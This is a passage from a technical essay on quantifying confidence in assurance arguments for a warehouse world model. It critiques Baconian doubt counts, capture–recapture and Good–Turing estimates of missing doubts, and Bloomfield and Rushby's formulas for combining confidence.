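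Viger also argues that a language model's mistakes do little harm here, because an invented defeater creates false doubt rather than false confidence. That is true of each suggestion, but a list of 171 can still create false confidence that it is complete if readers mistake its length for a thorough search. Graydon and Lehman worry that automation will tempt people to cut short the necessary thinking. They surveyed 14 works on language models and assurance arguments and concluded that the studies "have not demonstrated efficacy". They would like language models to be compared with a simpler alternative, such as giving people a checklist of common defeaters.

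Judging the suggestions is hard too. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, re-examined two experts' ratings of GPT-4's defeaters. The experts had given each defeater separate scores, from 0 to 2, for how well it explained what was wrong, where in the argument and why. Rohlinger and colleagues measured the experts' agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and found values from −0.02 to 0.44. In the cruise-control case, the experts gave the same "why" score to 42 of 75 defeaters, about as many as expected by chance.

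They also trained software to do the rating and report that it matched the human ratings with an average score of 0.84 out of 1. With the same method, the scores for each expert separately were much lower, between 0.43 and 0.69. In the collider case, the software gave the top mark for "what" to 47 of the 50 defeaters it was tested on, so it would barely separate good suggestions from bad ones.

Even this 2026 study relied on defeaters from GPT-4. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) has language models review whole assurance cases, but as of December 2026 nobody appears to have published a test of how well a current model finds missing defeaters. Current models are much more capable than GPT-4, so the old figures probably understate what they can do. An operator could test a current model by removing a few known doubts from an argument and counting how many it restores. The argument should be unpublished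 so that the model couldn't have learned the answers in training.

### Estimating how many doubts are missing

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same calculation, called capture–recapture, can give a rough estimate of how many doubts two teams have missed. Suppose team A lists 12 doubts about the warehouse argument, team B lists 10, and 8 appear on both lists. Team B found 8 of team A's 12, or two thirds. If it found two thirds of all the doubts there are, its 10 doubts imply a total of 15. In general,

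estimated total = (number found by A × number found by B) / number found by both = 12 × 10 / 8 = 15

Together the teams know of 12 + 10 − 8 = 14 different doubts, so the estimate is that one is missing.

This result depends on how people match the lists. Team A may have written "the cameras are inaccurate" and team B "the cameras are late". If a stricter reader decides that two of the eight matches are different doubts, the overlap falls to 6 and the estimated total rises to 20. The teams then know of 16 doubts, and an estimated four are missing instead of one. The experts who rated GPT-4's defeaters had low agreement, which suggests that people will often disagree about matches too.

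The calculation also assumes that team B is no more likely to find a doubt that team A found than one that team A missed. In practice, both teams are more likely to find obvious doubts than subtle ones. Suppose there are 30 doubts. Ten are obvious, and each team has a 90% chance of finding each one. The other 20 are subtle, and the chance is only 10%. On average, each team finds 9 obvious doubts and 2 subtle ones, and about 8.3 doubts appear on both lists. The formula then gives an estimated total of 11 × 11 / 8.3 ≈ 14.6 doubts. The teams have found about 13.7 between them, so they estimate that they have missed about one, when they have actually missed about 16.

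Using two language models as the two teams would risk this error, because they have learned from much of the same text. The opposite error, an estimate that is too high, can occur if one team studies only the data path and the other only incident reports, because they may have few doubts in common even when little is missing. If two reviewers search separate branches, the overlap may be zero, in which case the formula gives no answer.

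A different estimate, which the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed, uses a stream of findings instead of two lists. Suppose the operator has collected 40 independent findings, each an incident or a reviewer's objection, and sorted them by kind. Four of them are the only examples of their kind. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next finding will be of a new kind is

number of kinds seen exactly once / number of findings = 4 / 40 = 10%

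To see why, suppose we set aside each of the 40 findings in turn and check whether the other 39 include one of the same kind. They don't for the four findings that are the only examples of their kind, so in 4 of 40 cases the finding set aside would have been a surprise.

The 10% is the chance that the next finding will reveal a new kind of doubt, not the share of kinds that are missing. There could be one unseen kind that accounts for a tenth of future findings, or a hundred that each account for a thousandth. The figure is also rough because it rests on only four such findings. By chance there could easily have been two or seven, which would have given 5% or 17.5%.

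Blind spots make this estimate too optimistic as well. If the vehicle logs an incident only when its sensors detect a person, the 40 findings cannot include a case where the sensors missed someone, so the estimate does not account for such failures. Duplicates also lower the estimate. If two employees report every incident and the operator counts both reports, no kind will appear exactly once and the estimate falls to zero. Very broad categories can do the same, because if 40 findings are sorted into only seven kinds, every kind will probably appear more than once.

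These estimates are better at showing that doubts are missing than at showing that the list is complete, because their most likely errors make them too optimistic. The search should continue if two teams that searched the same argument found few of the same doubts, or if a quarter of new findings are of new kinds. An estimate that only one doubt is missing may just mean that both teams think alike and overlooked the same doubts.

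Neither estimate gives the probability that the claim is true, because both measure only the number of doubts, not whether the doubts are justified or how much they matter. The fifteenth doubt might be that the cameras freeze on cold mornings, when in fact they work well in the cold. Or it might be that the supplier tested 20 candidates, which could leave the operator with a model that fails too often. Whether the operator can accept not knowing is a separate decision that depends on what the vehicle would do if the model were wrong.

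## Counting refuted doubts as a measure of confidence

The warehouse map scores 4|6, which means that four of its six doubts have been refuted. The score is convenient for a manager who has no time to study the map, but it looks like a two-thirds chance that the claim is true, or at least like a grade that can be compared with the grades of other arguments. The notation comes from L. Jonathan Cohen, who attached conditions to it that eliminative argumentation later dropped.

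### Cohen's ranks

Cohen explained his measure using Karl von Frisch's research on whether bees can tell colours apart, which Graydon (2016) retells in *Defining Baconian Probability for Use in Assurance Argumentation*. Von Frisch placed a transparent source of sugar on blue cardboard and watched whether bees returned to it. Their return alone proved little, because they might have recognized the shape or the smell. He therefore varied shape, smell and other features to see whether any of them explained the bees' behaviour better than colour did.

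In Cohen's general method, each field of research has a list of relevant variables, which are kinds of circumstance that can falsify at least one hypothesis in that field. Researchers rank these variables by falsifying power, strongest first, using their experience of what has mattered before. They then design tests t₁, t₂, …, tₙ. The first test varies the first variable, the second varies the first two, and so on. If tᵢ is the last test that a hypothesis passes, its support is i|n.

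For the bees, a short series of tests might vary smell, then smell and shape, then smell, shape and position. A hypothesis with support 2|3 has survived changes of smell and shape, both separately and together. One with 3|3 has also survived changes of position. We can safely rank the second hypothesis above the first because it has passed every test that the first one passed. Testing the variables together matters because bees that cope with a new smell or a new shape might still get lost when both change.

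Repeating a test cannot raise the rank, because the circumstances stay the same, but it can lower the rank by showing that an earlier success was a mistake.

These ranks show which hypothesis has more support, but not how much more. The step from 1|3 to 2|3 may be much larger than the step from 2|3 to 3|3, so adding or averaging ranks makes no sense. Cohen also held that researchers cannot compare ranks from different fields, except at the two extremes of no support and full support. He rejected simply counting the trials a hypothesis had passed, partly because one variable can matter more than several others. For example, whether a bird is mating may be more relevant to a hypothesis about its plumage than the temperature is.

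Cohen distinguished this kind of support from statistical confidence, and the warehouse claim needs both. The run of 4,603 episodes provides statistical confidence, and varying the shift, the crowding and the visibility of people provides Cohen's kind of support. An operator can always collect a larger sample, but whether the claim holds under the new conditions depends on the model.

### Schum's chains of reasoning

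David Schum extended Cohen's ranks to arguments with more than one step, which most arguments have. In his main example, a witness reports that an event happened. To accept this, a court has to infer that the witness believes the report, that the belief reflects what the witness saw or heard, and that the witness's senses were accurate. Each inference has its own list of questions. Suppose the witness gives satisfactory answers to 4 of 6 questions about honesty, 3 of 5 about objectivity and 2 of 4 about eyesight and hearing. The total number of unanswered questions is two after the first step, four after the second and six after the third. Anyone who accepts the testimony is assuming that all six would have satisfactory answers.

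Schum used these sums to explain why longer chains give weaker support. In an earlier version he even combined the steps into one expression,

(i + j + k + 3) / (nᵥ + nₒ + nₛ + 3)

where i, j and k are the numbers of satisfactory answers, nᵥ, nₒ and nₛ are the numbers of questions, and the 3 gives the witness the benefit of the doubt once per step. For the witness above this comes to 12/18. Yet Schum also insisted, in the same works, that such grades "cannot be meaningfully combined in any algebraic way".

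Graydon suggests a reading that removes the contradiction. On this reading, the sums only illustrate why more answered questions should mean more support, and the actual grade is a list of three separate ranks. If a court asks witnesses the same questions in the same order, a witness with ranks 4, 3 and 2 has at least as much support as one with 3, 3 and 1, because none of the first witness's ranks is lower. A third witness with 3, 3 and 4 ranks lower than the first on honesty but higher on eyesight, so the grades don't determine which of those two has more support.

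The warehouse argument is also a chain, from the log to what happened in the tests, and from the tests to what will happen in use. If the cameras were wrong, broad test coverage cannot make up for it. Separate ranks keep such a weakness visible, whereas a sum would let good coverage offset it.

### From ranks to a count

Goodenough and colleagues took the notation from Cohen and Schum but changed its meaning. In their 2013 paper, n is the number of doubts identified and i is the number eliminated by argument or evidence. The keypad map contains eight doubts, but more specific ones have replaced two of them. Four of the remaining six have been eliminated, so its score is 4|6, the same as the warehouse's.

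To score a claim that rests on subclaims, they pool the doubts. If the subclaims score i|m and j|n, no doubt appears under both, and k of p further doubts about the parent claim are gone, the parent's score is

(i + j + k) | (m + n + p)

In the four-block program, the single test removed three of the four doubts about the blocks. A proof removed the only doubt about the inference rule. Three doubts about the evidence remained, such as whether the test ran on the current version. The pooled score is 4|8, meaning that four of the eight doubts were removed.

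Goodenough and colleagues use the same program to show that the count is not a probability. If each block has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing an egregious error, the chance that all four are free of such errors is 0.999⁴, or about 99.6%, before testing and 99.9% afterward. The probability barely changes because errors were unlikely from the start, but the test refutes three of the four doubts about the blocks, so the count goes from 0|4 to 3|4. They find the count more informative about why the test was worth running, and in this example they are right.

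The count can also stay the same when the evidence gets stronger. If the warehouse model passed 9,206 independent episodes instead of 4,603, a model that fails in 1 of every 1,000 episodes would have a 0.01% chance of doing as well by luck, down from 1%. The score would still be 4|6, because doubt 1 was already refuted.

### Graydon's objections

Graydon, a NASA researcher, argues that a count of refuted doubts lacks the conditions that made Cohen's ranks valid. Cohen's tests belonged to one class of hypotheses and were ordered, with each test including the ones before it. Doubts on a confidence map need not meet any of these conditions.

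Counting doubts gives important and trivial ones equal weight. Graydon imagines an argument that software meets a safety requirement because it passed its tests. The tests might have run on the wrong version, or a random bit flip in a computer's memory might have corrupted the test report while somebody was writing it. Ruling out only one of these doubts scores 1|2, whichever one it is, although the first is a common mistake and the second is a remote possibility.

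If the doubts have no agreed order, a higher score can go with weaker support. Refuting three trivial doubts out of four gives 3|4, while refuting the two serious ones out of another four gives 2|4. This cannot happen in Cohen's series, where anything that reaches the third test has passed the first two. A higher rank means better support only if there is some agreed order, though Graydon does not require that order to be perfect or ask engineers to investigate doubts in a fixed sequence.

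Scores from different kinds of inference are not comparable either, because the inferences face different doubts. A 3|5 for the step from test results to reliability cannot be compared with a 3|5 for the step from a design review to clear keypad markings. Graydon follows Cohen in making an exception for the extremes, 0|n and n|n. Even this exception seems too generous for eliminative arguments. In Cohen's method the field supplies the list of variables, but the author of a confidence map writes the list of doubts. An author who thinks of only one doubt and refutes it scores 1|1, which counts as total confidence.

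Honest analysts can also give the same evidence different scores. In Goodenough and colleagues' own example, the four-block program has two possible paths, and its single test follows one of them. An analyst who lists a doubt for each path gets 1|2, while one who lists a doubt for each block gets 3|4.

Graydon considers the defence that real doubts are usually similar enough in importance for a count to be useful. That might be true, but supporters would have to show it by naming a benefit of the count, demonstrating that benefit, and showing that it outweighs the harm done when a weaker argument gets a higher score. Graydon knew of no study that had done the last two. He recommends giving the count a name other than "Baconian probability" so that nobody assumes it has the validity of Cohen's ranks.

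### How far the replies succeed

The method's founders anticipated several of these points. In a 2013 workshop paper that Graydon quotes, they admit that two doubts may differ in importance and still produce the same score. They reply that competent developers would not list low-impact doubts, just as they would not include far-fetched hazards in a safety case.

This deals with the bit flip, but not with differences in importance among the doubts that belong on the list. All six warehouse doubts are serious, but wrong camera positions would make both test logs worthless, whereas if the model missed people behind racks, the log of ordinary episodes would still be valid. Deciding which doubts are too trivial to list also requires judging their importance, and the count then ignores that judgment for every doubt on the list.

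Goodenough and colleagues' better reply is that readers should look at the residual doubt instead of the score. They warn against treating 3|4 as a stronger result than 1|2 in the program example, because both leave one doubt open.

However, the two counts agree partly by coincidence. If the untested path ran through three blocks of its own instead of one, the same test would leave one path but three blocks unchecked. The number of open doubts therefore depends on how the author divides them, just as the score does. Only a description of what remains unchecked, such as "nobody has run this branch of the program", is the same either way.

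So the reply is good advice to read the list of open doubts, but it doesn't justify the score. If the score shouldn't be compared with another argument's score, it has few uses left. The safest is to track one argument over time. If the warehouse list stays fixed and a new check raises the score from 4|6 to 5|6 without reopening any doubt, the operator has refuted one more doubt and all its earlier refutations still stand. That comparison is sound for the same reason as Cohen's.

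### What happens to the warehouse score

Lists of doubts rarely stay fixed. An author could divide doubt 2, the refuted doubt about the positions used for scoring, into three: the cameras reported positions late, shifted everyone's position to one side, or were inaccurate near the edge of their view. If the original check covered all three, the score rises from 4|6 to 6|8 although nobody has learned anything. Other changes to the map affect the score just as oddly.

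| Change to the original map | Score | Open doubts | What the operator has learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divide refuted doubt 2 into three | 6 of 8 | 2 | Nothing |
| Merge open doubts 5 and 6 | 4 of 5 | 1 | Nothing |
| Divide open doubt 5 into three | 4 of 8 | 4 | Nothing |
| Add the open doubt about the supplier's 20 candidates | 4 of 7 | 3 | Version 3.1 may have passed by luck |
| Check the building and refute doubt 5 | 5 of 6 | 1 | The warehouse has not changed |

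Merging the two open doubts into one, "unless something has changed or somebody overlooked something", has almost the same effect on the score as inspecting the racks. It also halves the number of open doubts, so a manager who counts only those, as advised, would still see an improvement.

Dividing a doubt can help the operator find a gap in the evidence. For example, the operator might notice that the check never covered the edge of the cameras' view. The map would then show five of eight doubts refuted, a smaller share than before, even though finding the gap was useful.

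The fall from 4|6 to 4|7 after the discovery about the supplier is reasonable, because the operator now has a new reason for doubt. But the count is misleading when used to compare operators, because one who never asks how the supplier chose version 3.1 keeps 4|6 with the same model in the same building. If a company required three quarters of all doubts to be refuted before a vehicle could drive, the easiest way to qualify would be to divide doubt 2 into three. Goodenough and colleagues assume that developers will not choose the scope of their doubts in order to mislead, but even honest developers can divide the same doubts differently.

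### Turning the count into a curve

Duan, Rayadurgam and colleagues (2016), in *Representation of Confidence in Assurance Cases Using the Beta Distribution*, take the count a step further and convert it into a probability distribution. The beta distribution is a family of curves between 0 and 1 that statisticians often use to describe an unknown probability. Two numbers, α and β, determine its shape:

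f(x) ∝ xᵅ⁻¹(1 − x)ᵝ⁻¹, with mean α / (α + β)

Duan and colleagues use a beta distribution, setting α to the number of refuted doubts and β to the number still open. They measure uncertainty by the distance between the curve's two inflection points. This distinguishes 4|5 (four of five doubts refuted) from 8|10, which has the same mean but a narrower curve. They consider confidence higher for 8|10 because more doubts have been found and refuted.

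But an author can turn a score of 4|5 into 8|10 by splitting every doubt in two. For the warehouse, the original score gives α = 4 and β = 2, with a mean of 0.67. Splitting doubt 2 raises α to 6 and the mean to 0.75, and lowers the measured uncertainty from 0.50 to 0.33. The curve now suggests that the operator has more confidence and better grounds for it, although the author only reworded one line of the map.

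The underlying problem is that this method treats doubts as repeated trials. Each toss of a coin gives information about the same unknown quantity, the coin's chance of landing heads, so more tosses justify a narrower curve. But refuting a doubt about the cameras gives no information about whether the racks have moved. An open doubt also differs from a toss that came up tails, because nobody has yet found out whether the doubt is justified. When the operator adds the uninvestigated doubt about the supplier, β rises to 3 and the measured uncertainty falls slightly, to 0.49, although discovering an unanswered question should not make anyone less uncertain.

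Duan and colleagues agree that doubts differ in importance, and propose five weights, from 0.5 for very low impact to 2 for very high. But they apply these weights to pieces of evidence and subclaims, not to individual doubts. The doubts about the wrong software version and the bit flip concern the same test results, so they would still count equally.

Duan and colleagues show how much such choices matter with the example of an X-ray scanner whose software and timer should each prevent excessive radiation. Pooling all doubts gives 16|30 and a mean of 0.53. Giving the software branch more weight gives 43.5|61 and a mean of 0.71. Duan and colleagues also try relying on the better-supported branch alone, which gives 11|13 and a mean of 0.85. This last version is sensible because the safeguards are redundant. Excessive radiation requires both to fail, which a pooled count ignores. But all three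 figures are based on the same evidence, and a reader who sees only one of them could not tell.

### Whether the count tracks the truth

These examples show that the count can mislead, but they don't show how often it does. The count can still be useful if arguments with higher scores usually turn out to be right. Duan and colleagues left an objective evaluation of their approach to future work. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of whether scores of this kind predict which claims are true.

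The most recent assessment, the dissertation *Confidence in Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Diemert, 2026), calls the usefulness of the count "uncertain" and repeats Graydon's objections. It also describes i as the number of residual doubts, although i was originally defined as the number of doubts refuted. On that reading, 4|6 would mean that four doubts are still open. Busy managers could easily make the same mistake, since even a specialist has made it.

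Practitioners seem to value doubts more than scores. Diemert interviewed 19 people who work on assurance cases. Twelve had used defeaters, and three had used "counting ratios", a category that probably includes scores like this one. Thirteen had a negative opinion of quantitative methods in general, and one of them said that "a number with no basis in reality is worse than no number." The sample is small and opinions are not evidence about accuracy, but the interviews suggest that people can use the method without the score. BlackBerry QNX likewise describes its eliminative approach as "still not quantitative".

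Diemert and colleagues, including Goodenough and Weinstock, two of the method's founders, have since rated confidence that a doubt is resolved as unknown, low, moderate or high. For the doubt that a sorting program has a defect, code inspection and unit tests together justify moderate confidence, and adding a formal proof raises it. The higher grade requires all the evidence for the lower one, so these grades are closer to Cohen's ranks than the count of refuted doubts is. They leave open how to combine the grades across a whole argument.

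Researchers could test the count fairly easily. They could ask several teams to map the same evidence independently and compare the scores. If one team reports 4|6 and another 9|10, the score depends too much on who drew the map. Unlike with an assurance case for an aircraft, they could also check the scores against the truth by building arguments about many small world models in a simulator, then running millions more episodes to find each model's failure rate.

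In *On the Necessity of Evaluating Safety Evidence Weight*, Grigorova and Maibaum suggest a more modest use for the count. They agree that Cohen's measure allows no algebra and has no natural unit, but think it suits what the economist John Maynard Keynes called the weight of evidence. This is the balance between what people know and don't know about a question, regardless of which answer the evidence favours. On this view, 4|6 shows how far the operator has got through its list, and a separate measure is needed to show how strongly the evidence supports the claim. This describes the number fairly, though the number still depends on how the author divided the list.

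### Naming the doubts and ranking the versions

The operator can avoid the problem by naming the open doubts. For the warehouse, these are doubt 5, about changes to the building, and doubt 6, about gaps in the list. The operator should also state what would settle each one. Somebody with the old floor plan could check the racks in a morning, whereas defending the list requires outside reviewers and a call to the supplier. A manager can act on this information, and it stays the same however the refuted doubts are worded.

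Ranks are still useful for comparing versions of a model, provided the operator fixes the order of the tests before seeing any results. Suppose incident records from other sites show that hidden people cause the most forecasting failures, followed by unusual postures and then dim light. The first test would include both visible and hidden people. The second would combine these with standing and kneeling postures, and the third would add bright and dim light. A version that copes with hidden people but not kneeling ones ranks 1|3, and a version that copes with kneeling people but not hidden ones ranks 0|3. Putting posture first would reverse their ranks.

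Such a series requires many episodes. With two settings for each variable, the third test covers eight combinations, and requiring 4,603 successes in each takes 36,824 independent episodes. This test is also stricter than the warehouse claim, which limits only the overall failure rate. But if version 3.2 reaches 3|3 and version 3.1 stops at 2|3, the operator can say that the newer version has passed every test the older one passed, as well as the test in dim light. The ranks do not show how much safer the newer version is, and they are meaningless if the cameras recorded the wrong positions.

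## Putting probabilities on the argument

A manager can use a list of open doubts to decide what to check next, but not to judge how much confidence the finished argument deserves. In their December 2025 report, Bloomfield and Rushby describe a way to quantify that confidence. They treat it as a subjective probability, an assessor's own estimate of how likely the claim is to be true.

Confidence here is the probability, in the assessor's judgment, that the warehouse claim is true, meaning that the model fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 episodes. It is separate from the failure rate itself. An assessor with 90% confidence sees a 10% chance that the failure rate is at or above the limit, and does not expect 10% of forecasts to fail.

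Prior confidence also affects how much assessors can conclude from a test. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, consider a system that has run for n hours without a failure. If assessors know nothing else about it, its chance of getting through another n hours is only about 50%. If they were already 95% confident that it had no critical faults, they can expect about 10n more hours without a critical failure. Aircraft makers need this prior confidence because testing alone would take around 115,000 years to support the failure rate expected of an airliner. They can justify it by examining the design, which is much harder to do with a trained network.

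### Formulas for combining confidence

Bloomfield and Rushby calculate probabilities only after reviewers have judged the argument sound and have either refuted each defeater or accepted it as negligible. They no longer recommend their two older formulas for general use. One multiplied the confidence in all subclaims, and the other added up the doubts. Both gave very low confidence for large arguments, whatever their structure.

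The new method asks how the subclaims work together. Imagine all the scenarios in which the parent claim would be false, each with its own probability. Each subclaim rules out some of them, and confidence in the parent claim depends on how much they rule out between them. If c is the confidence in a subclaim and d = 1 − c is the doubt, there are four main cases:

- Independent subclaims support the same parent by different means, such as testing a program and analysing its code. The doubts multiply, so the parent's doubt is d₁ × d₂ × … × dₙ.
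- Partitioned subclaims each cover a separate part of the problem, such as one hazard. The parent's confidence is the weighted average w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ, where each weight is that part's share of the risk.
- Contained subclaims overlap completely, so the strongest one rules out everything the others do. The parent's confidence is the largest of c₁, …, cₙ.
- Sequential subclaims each depend on the success of the ones before. The parent's confidence is c₁ × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1 and 2), and so on.

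The assessor then multiplies the result by the confidence in the sideclaim, for example that the listed hazards are the only ones.

Bloomfield and Rushby apply the old and new formulas to the same three confidences, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8:

| How the subclaims relate | Calculation | Confidence in the parent |
|---|---|---|
| All must hold, relationship unknown | 1 − (0.1 + 0.15 + 0.2) | 0.55 |
| All must hold, independent | 0.9 × 0.85 × 0.8 | 0.612 |
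| Sequential | 0.9 × 0.89 × 0.95 | 0.761 |
| Partitioned, equal weights | (0.9 + 0.85 + 0.8) / 3 | 0.85 |
| Partitioned, weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 | 0.45 + 0.255 + 0.16 | 0.865 |
| Contained | largest of the three | 0.9 |
| Independent support for the same claim | 1 − 0.1 × 0.15 × 0.2 | 0.997 |

The remaining doubt is 45% in the first row and 0.3% in the last, a factor of 150. Choosing the formula therefore deserves more of an assessor's time than deciding between 0.85 and 0.87 for one subclaim.

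### A sequence of three steps

The hypothetical cyberattack case in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* shows why this choice matters. Its parent claim is that if an AI system enables a novel kind of attack, the developer will detect the attack and take the system offline within seven days. Three subclaims support it: monitoring detects the attack within one day, staff update the safety case within five days of detection, and they take the system offline within one day of the safety claim becoming false.

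For each subclaim, the study multiplies an invented confidence in the evidence by an invented confidence in a sideclaim:

- detection: 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48
- revision: 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81
- removal: 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56

The doubts add up to more than 1, so the most cautious formula gives zero confidence in the parent claim. Multiplying the three confidences gives 0.22, and a further sideclaim at 0.8 lowers this to 0.17. To reach 95%, each of the seven inputs would have to be about 99.3%, which the study describes as very hard to achieve for a new technology.

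The formula for independent support would have given 1 − 0.52 × 0.19 × 0.44, or about 96%. Using it here would be a serious mistake, because a reliable off switch doesn't help if nobody detects the attack. Multiplying the subclaims' probabilities instead gives 0.48 × 0.81 × 0.56, or about 0.22. Bloomfield and Rushby call this product exact because each later subclaim assumes that the earlier step succeeded, but it is exact only for the chance that all three steps meet their deadlines. The developer could miss one of those deadlines and still finish within seven days, for example if detection took two days and revision four, so 0.22 is a lower limit for the parent claim.

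### The warehouse calculation

Suppose the warehouse operator has two kinds of evidence that version 3.1 meets its limit. Field tests give a confidence of 0.95, and comparing logged predictions with what happened next gives 0.90. All the values here are invented. If the two kinds of evidence are independent, the doubts multiply to 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, and the combined confidence is 0.995.

The argument also needs two sideclaims: the list of doubts is complete, and the warehouse has not changed. While doubts 5 and 6 remain open, Bloomfield and Rushby's method does not allow a calculation at all. Suppose, then, that reviewers have looked into both and accepted the sideclaims, with a confidence of 0.8 in the list and 0.9 in the unchanged warehouse. The result is

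0.995 × 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 0.72

If the two kinds of evidence overlap completely, the logged predictions add nothing, and the result is 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 0.68. The overlap is probably partial, because both kinds rely on the ceiling cameras. If there is a 3% chance that faulty cameras spoiled both, and their other weaknesses are independent, the combined confidence is about 0.97 before accounting for the side claims and 0.70 after.

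The sideclaims matter more than the tests, as a few changes to the inputs show:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| None | 0.72 |
| Perfect field tests (1.0 instead of 0.95) | 0.72 |
| Certainty that the warehouse is unchanged (1.0 instead of 0.9) | 0.80 |
| A better search for missing doubts (0.95 instead of 0.8) | 0.85 |

Further testing cannot raise the result above 0.72, because 0.8 × 0.9 is already 0.72. The operator should spend its money on outside reviewers.

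But 0.72 is easy to misread. It is the probability that the argument works, and the claim can be true even if the argument fails. Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025), in *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic*, write down a formula that allows for this by treating a claim as 50% likely when its sideclaim fails:

P(claim) = P(subclaims) × P(sideclaim) + 0.5 × (1 − P(sideclaim))

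For the warehouse, this gives 0.86 instead of 0.72. They then advise against using it, because the 0.5 represents complete ignorance but looks like knowledge. It seems better to report the 0.72 as a lower limit.

### Counterexamples to earlier methods

Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, reviewed 12 earlier methods for NASA. They tried to reproduce each method's published example, then altered it to see whether the result remained plausible. They found counterexamples for nine of the methods. Two others had no example they could reproduce, and the last method's example was unsuitable for the exercise.

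In six methods, good evidence about one matter could hide missing or contrary evidence about another. Under one method, an argument about 21 hazards scored 0.801, and the score fell only to 0.765 when Graydon and Holloway cut the support for one hazard from 0.80 to 0.05. Another method produced "very high" confidence in a system's safety despite very low confidence that the system met one of its four safety requirements.

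Some results also depended on how the author grouped the hazards. Graydon and Holloway merged 19 well-supported hazards into one, without changing the system or the evidence. They report that the score fell from 0.765 to 0.079, but they got the second figure by mistakenly dividing the total for the three remaining hazards by 21. Dividing by three gives 0.555, so the grouping still affects the score, but much less than they reported.

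In their most striking example, they lowered confidence that a hazard list was complete from 99.9% to 0.1%, and confidence in the system's safety fell only from 90.0% to 86.4%. The method used a fixed table of probabilities that treated the argument's premises as at least 80% likely to be adequate even if the list was incomplete. The method's inventors had called that table "very arbitrary". For a world model, this would be the worst place for such a fault, because the completeness of the list is often the weakest part of the argument.

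### Testing the reply

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their method avoids these results. They say reviewers would reject an argument with such a doubtful hazard list before anyone calculated anything. If someone did the calculation anyway, multiplying by the sideclaim's probability would give 0.9 × 0.999 ≈ 90% in the good case and 0.9 × 0.001 = 0.09% in the bad one. (They quote the lower input as 0.01%, which gives 0.009%.) This answers the hazard-list example, provided readers interpret 0.09% as the support the argument gives, not as the chance that the system is safe.

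The reply to hidden weaknesses is less complete. It relies on reviewers to reject weak subclaims, but the method sets no minimum confidence for calling a subclaim true. Suppose the operator divides the warehouse into 20 zones of equal weight, with a confidence of 0.99 in 19 of them and 0.6 in the loading bay. If a lenient reviewer accepts the loading bay, the average is 0.97, and a manager who sees only that figure won't know the loading bay is a problem. Bloomfield and Rushby would have assessors look at the separate values, which solves the problem, but the assessors then find the weakness from those values rather than from the average.

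They call the objection about dividing hazards "contrived", because a partition should follow natural boundaries. Their own formula provides a better answer. Two subclaims at 95% and 50% average 72.5%, and replacing the first with ten subclaims at 95% raises the unweighted average to 90.9%. If the ten share the weight of the subclaim they replaced, the average stays at 72.5%. The increase comes from giving every subclaim equal weight, as the examples that Graydon and Holloway examined did.

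Bloomfield and Rushby's example of independent support has a different problem. Testing gives 95% confidence that a program has no unreachable code, and an analysis of the code gives 90%, so together they give 99.5%. Bloomfield and Rushby then multiply this by their 90% confidence in the sideclaim that the two are sufficiently diverse, and get 89.5%. Adding the analysis has therefore lowered the confidence below the 95% from testing alone. Multiplying assumes that none of the evidence counts if the sideclaim is false, but the tests would still support the claim. Allowing for that gives 0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 95%, or about 99%. Multiplying is more reasonable in the warehouse example, because a missing doubt or a moved rack could undermine both kinds of evidence.

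The formula for independent support can also count an assessor's initial opinion twice. Suppose the warehouse assessor was 80% confident in version 3.1 before seeing any evidence. The 0.95 and the 0.90 then both include that initial 80%. If the two kinds of evidence are independent once we know whether the claim is true, Bayes' theorem gives a combined confidence of 0.977, not 0.995. That leaves 2.3% doubt, more than four times the formula's 0.5%. The two calculations nearly agree when the assessor starts from 50%. Bloomfield and Rushby ask assessors to check first that evidence distinguishes a true claim from a false one. This check excludes worthless evidence but does not remove the double counting.

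Even if a method avoids the counterexamples to other methods, its probabilities could still be wrong. Graydon and Holloway suggest testing whether different people get similar results for the same argument, whether different acceptable arguments about the same system give similar results, and whether systems with higher scores have fewer accidents. Bloomfield and Rushby give worked examples but no test of this kind.

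### Other ways to calculate

Dempster–Shafer theory separates disbelief from ignorance. An assessor might assign 0.7 to "the claim is true" and 0.1 to "the claim is false", and leave 0.2 uncommitted. Belief in the claim is then 0.7, and its plausibility, the highest probability the evidence allows, is 0.9. This separation is attractive for an open doubt, about which nobody knows anything yet. Combining several sources is difficult, and researchers have proposed many competing rules for doing it. Bloomfield and Rushby consider the theory a poor fit for the interior of an argument, where they want to use logic to determine whether a step is sound.

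A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain quantities in which arrows show what depends on what. It is the best of these tools for representing shared causes, such as the warehouse cameras. Bloomfield and Rushby use one for a program whose tests rely on an "oracle", which decides whether each output is correct. With their invented inputs, a faulty program passes its tests 33% of the time, mainly because the oracle is poor. Requiring a specification that is easier to test lowers this to 13%. The author has to supply a probability for every combination of causes, though, and a network generated automatically from the argument would miss dependencies that the argument does not show.

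*Certus* (Diemert and Weber, 2025) replaces exact numbers with words. "High" confidence fully includes values from 0.6 to 0.8 and partly includes values somewhat outside that range. The person making the argument writes a rule for each step, for example that code inspection alone can never justify more than "high" confidence. A reviewer can read such a rule and object to it, which is harder with a formula inside a software tool. For the warehouse, a rule could be that confidence in the claim is never higher than confidence in the list of doubts.

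The built-in rule for merging evidence is less cautious. It gives each word a score and averages the scores, so 19 premises at "very high" and one at "very low" would average to "high". Diemert and Weber have so far tried Certus only on a fragment of a cruise-control case, and they say that whether its results are trustworthy still needs to be studied.

### The case against numbers

Graydon and Holloway reject using such figures to decide whether a critical system may enter service, mainly because of the lack of evidence that the figures are trustworthy. They add that people may trust a precise-looking number more than an equally uncertain judgment in words. Hafver and colleagues share this worry. They point out that readers cannot tell from a number how much its author knew, and that this information is lost as the number is passed up the argument.

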